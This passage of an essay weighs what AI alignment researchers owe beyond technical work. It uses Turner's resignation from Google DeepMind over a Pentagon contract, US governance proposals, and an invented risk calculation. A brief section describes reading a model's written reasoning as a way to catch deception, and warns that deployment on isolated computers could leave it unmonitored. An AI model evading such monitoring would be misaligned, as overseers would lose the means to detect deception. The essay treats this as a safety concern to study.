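A researcher inside a company may know who the customer is. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its agreement with the Pentagon, wrote that Google had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Modifying the filters resembles the toolmaker removing the speaker from the tracker, but there may be an innocent reason for it. A bomb-disposal team, for example, needs answers about explosives that a company would not give to the public. The engineer who changes the filter should find out whether the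 request has such a reason.

### Role and replaceability

Barak's argument about mandates is a good reason not to build a model that secretly disobeys an elected government. Building one would, in Bronowski's terms, overrule the public. But a researcher can accept the argument and still warn the public, design a safeguard or turn down a job. The argument also does not show that someone else is able to take over the duty, as Douglas requires. Barak himself thinks that the laws have not kept up with AI, and that Congress and the courts have adapted much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

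Refusing a customer may achieve little when that customer has other suppliers, as the Pentagon does. Governments can also control AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models, an objection Ball and Hackemann discuss.

Alignment researchers are harder to replace than most engineers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that at most 2 per cent of AI publications are about safety. A safety specialist therefore has more influence when she objects to something, but her leaving is also a greater loss, because there may be nobody to take over her work.

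### How much governance the trade-off needs

Suppose a new alignment technique cuts the risk of a catastrophic accident with misaligned AI from 10 to 6 per cent. It also makes AI more useful to people with bad intentions, and raises the risk of an attempt at catastrophic misuse from 3 to 9 per cent. Assume that an accident and a successful misuse would be equally bad, and that the two risks can simply be added together. If governance stops a share *g* of the attempts, the technique lowers the total risk when:

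6 + 9(1 − *g*) < 10 + 3(1 − *g*)

This simplifies to 6(1 − *g*) < 4, so governance has to stop more than a third of the attempts.

| Share of attempts stopped | Total risk without the technique | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 15% |
| One third | 12% | 12% |
| Half | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Nine tenths | 10.3% | 6.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a researcher who leaves misuse to governance is assuming governance will work well enough for her technique to do more good than harm. How well it has to work depends on how bad misuse would be. If misuse were half as bad as an accident, the technique would be worth having even with no governance. If it were twice as bad, governance would have to stop more than two thirds of attempts at misuse.

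The researcher can also reduce attempted misuse herself. If she adds a safeguard that holds it to 6 per cent instead of 9, the technique lowers the total risk even if governance stops none of it.

### Who would receive the decision

The scientists of 1945 needed a recipient with good information, enough independence to say no, and time to think. American AI governance in December 2026 falls well short of that.

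Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

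Some states have moved faster. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes similar duties that begin in New York on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting limit and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws will give officials much better information, but mostly about decisions companies have already made.

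Outside evaluators have recently gained better access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Access like this can change an evaluator's judgement. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, examples missing from the public version led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But evaluators still depend on the companies for access and on others to act on their warnings.

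All of this is mainly about catastrophes and company safety, and much less about legitimacy. The way researchers define misuse can also hide problems of legitimacy. Shah and colleagues define it as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so by their definition an agency that spies on protesters with the developer's permission is not misusing the model.

If half of the extra misuse in the example came from officials whom nobody could stop, governance would have to stop more than two thirds of the rest for the technique to lower the total risk. Some industry leaders also want a stronger institution to handle the problems that researchers leave to governance. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, the Google DeepMind leader has asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee the most advanced developers.

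### Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner was a core contributor to Shah and colleagues' plan, which left structural risks to others. Within a year he was trying to address a problem the plan did not cover. Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that after Department of Homeland Security officers shot two people dead in January 2026, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He began a campaign to stop the sales, and the campaign soon turned to the Pentagon's demand that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their models.

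Turner guessed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, but that it might listen to a few people who were hard to replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and he then joined a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The *New York Times* reported that Google employees' support for the brief had made some officials warier of relying on the company.

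Turner also used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for rules on government contracts. It ruled out AI that chose targets without human control and AI that profiled people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two members from Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay a contract by up to ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but all the company's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report.

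Dean did not take up a suggestion that he lead the review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their juniors seemed excited but said an answer would take months, and the senior staff never gave one. In late April Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed the agreement, whose ethical language he considered non-binding. He left on 9 June.

This is only his side of the story, and a version of the essay on GreaterWrong includes a warning that readers cannot verify how he characterises people. He does not know whether Dean threatened to resign. He assumes not, because he thinks a threat would have won at least some binding terms. He accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. He hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might hold out together.

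The proposal's main weakness was that everything depended on the chief scientist, Dean, who would choose the review body. Dean left in August to start a company, with no public sign that the contract was the reason. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive at the same time. In a shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society cannot rely on ethical people standing firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

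Turner also gives a reason why alignment researchers cannot easily leave contracts to other people. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. He expects the military to run Google's model on isolated computers, where nobody trained to spot deception would read that reasoning. If he is right, the contract weakens a protection against misalignment, the problem alignment researchers accept as their own.

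### The duties that might remain

A researcher who accepts that she owes something more has several options, and each would change a different part of the calculation.

| What she could do | Likely effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how others could misuse her method | Governance stops more attempts | People may ignore the warning |
| Build safeguards | Fewer attempts, or fewer that succeed | The operator may remove them |
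| Strengthen the recipient | Governance stops more attempts | It is slow |
| Set conditions on use | Fewer attempts by customers | She may be unable to check compliance |
| Refuse the work | No extra misuse, if nobody replaces her | Accident risk stays at 10% |

Disclosure is the least burdensome step for researchers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical paper on alignment to include a short assessment of whether its technique could help malicious people. Researchers may not take these assessments seriously. Ball and Hackemann report that most of the impact statements at a major AI conference in 2020 were superficial, and that another conference still accepts a standard sentence when a work's effects are well established. A useful assessment would be specific. It might explain that a method works only for someone who has the model's weights, so the people to worry about are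 the model's developers and anyone who steals the weights.

Barak thinks safeguards matter more than the wording of contracts. He wants AI companies to test for threats to democracy, such as mass surveillance and selective prosecution, as carefully as they test for help with biological weapons. A LessWrong commenter objected that the government may try to get around safeguards that have no legal backing. That seems right when the government is the customer. Safeguards that outsiders can use do not have this problem. For example, Ball and Hackemann propose tests that would reveal censorship in a model without its developer's cooperation.

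Strengthening the recipient is the most attractive option in the long run. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that measures such as independent risk assessments and clear liability would often avoid the trade-off by reducing both accidents and misuse. Barak suggests using AI as an inspector. Agencies could let it read far more secret material than they would show a person, because they could erase its memory afterwards. But he adds that overseers, the press and ordinary citizens would all need access to strong models. Alignment researchers could help legislators choose and test these systems, much as the atomic scientists explained physics to Congress in 1945.

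It makes more sense for researchers to refuse particular jobs, or set conditions on them, than to treat the whole field this way. For example, a researcher can keep working on deception in models and still refuse to write a list of political questions that a chatbot must not answer.

An alignment researcher's duties depend on her position. A university researcher who publishes a general method should at least disclose its risks and consider a design that is harder to abuse. Someone who tunes a model for a known customer should also ask what the model is for, object in writing if the purpose is bad, and be prepared to refuse. Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who later resigned, complained that the company had responded to employees' worries by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. An employee in her position should not accept that answer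 unless she can check what the leaders have agreed to.

### Distraction and politics

Defenders of the division of labour can reply that these duties would take scarce researchers away from the most urgent problem. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030. A good researcher may also be a poor lobbyist. Turner spent months on a campaign that did not change the contract.

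Working on governance would take time from alignment research, but it need not take much. Suppose alignment researchers spent 5 per cent of their effort on governance, and the technique then cut accident risk to 6.2 per cent instead of 6. That would be worth doing if it raised the share of attempted misuse that governance stops by a little over 2 percentage points, since 2.2 per cent of 9 is about 0.2. A group of twenty could also appoint one person to follow the laws and talk to regulators, provided that the other nineteen told her what their methods could do.

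The worry about politics is harder to answer. Turner's campaign began with anger at a particular government's officers. Officials who come to see alignment researchers as opponents may stop listening to evidence about dangerous models. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, hesitated before featuring Turner's essay, partly because it seemed meant as a "social move".

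Researchers also disagree about what counts as misuse. Ball and Hackemann try to avoid the dispute by counting only violations of internationally recognised human rights and uses that serve a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users. The second category could cover many ordinary business decisions, and people's politics will affect where they draw the line.

Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping their findings separate from their political opinions. They could run the same censorship tests on American and Chinese models and publish all the results, whichever government they embarrass. They could also ask for rules that bind any administration, such as one letting a congressional committee see the full text of military AI contracts. A researcher who wants to campaign against a particular government can still do so as a citizen, as Bridgman thought scientists should.
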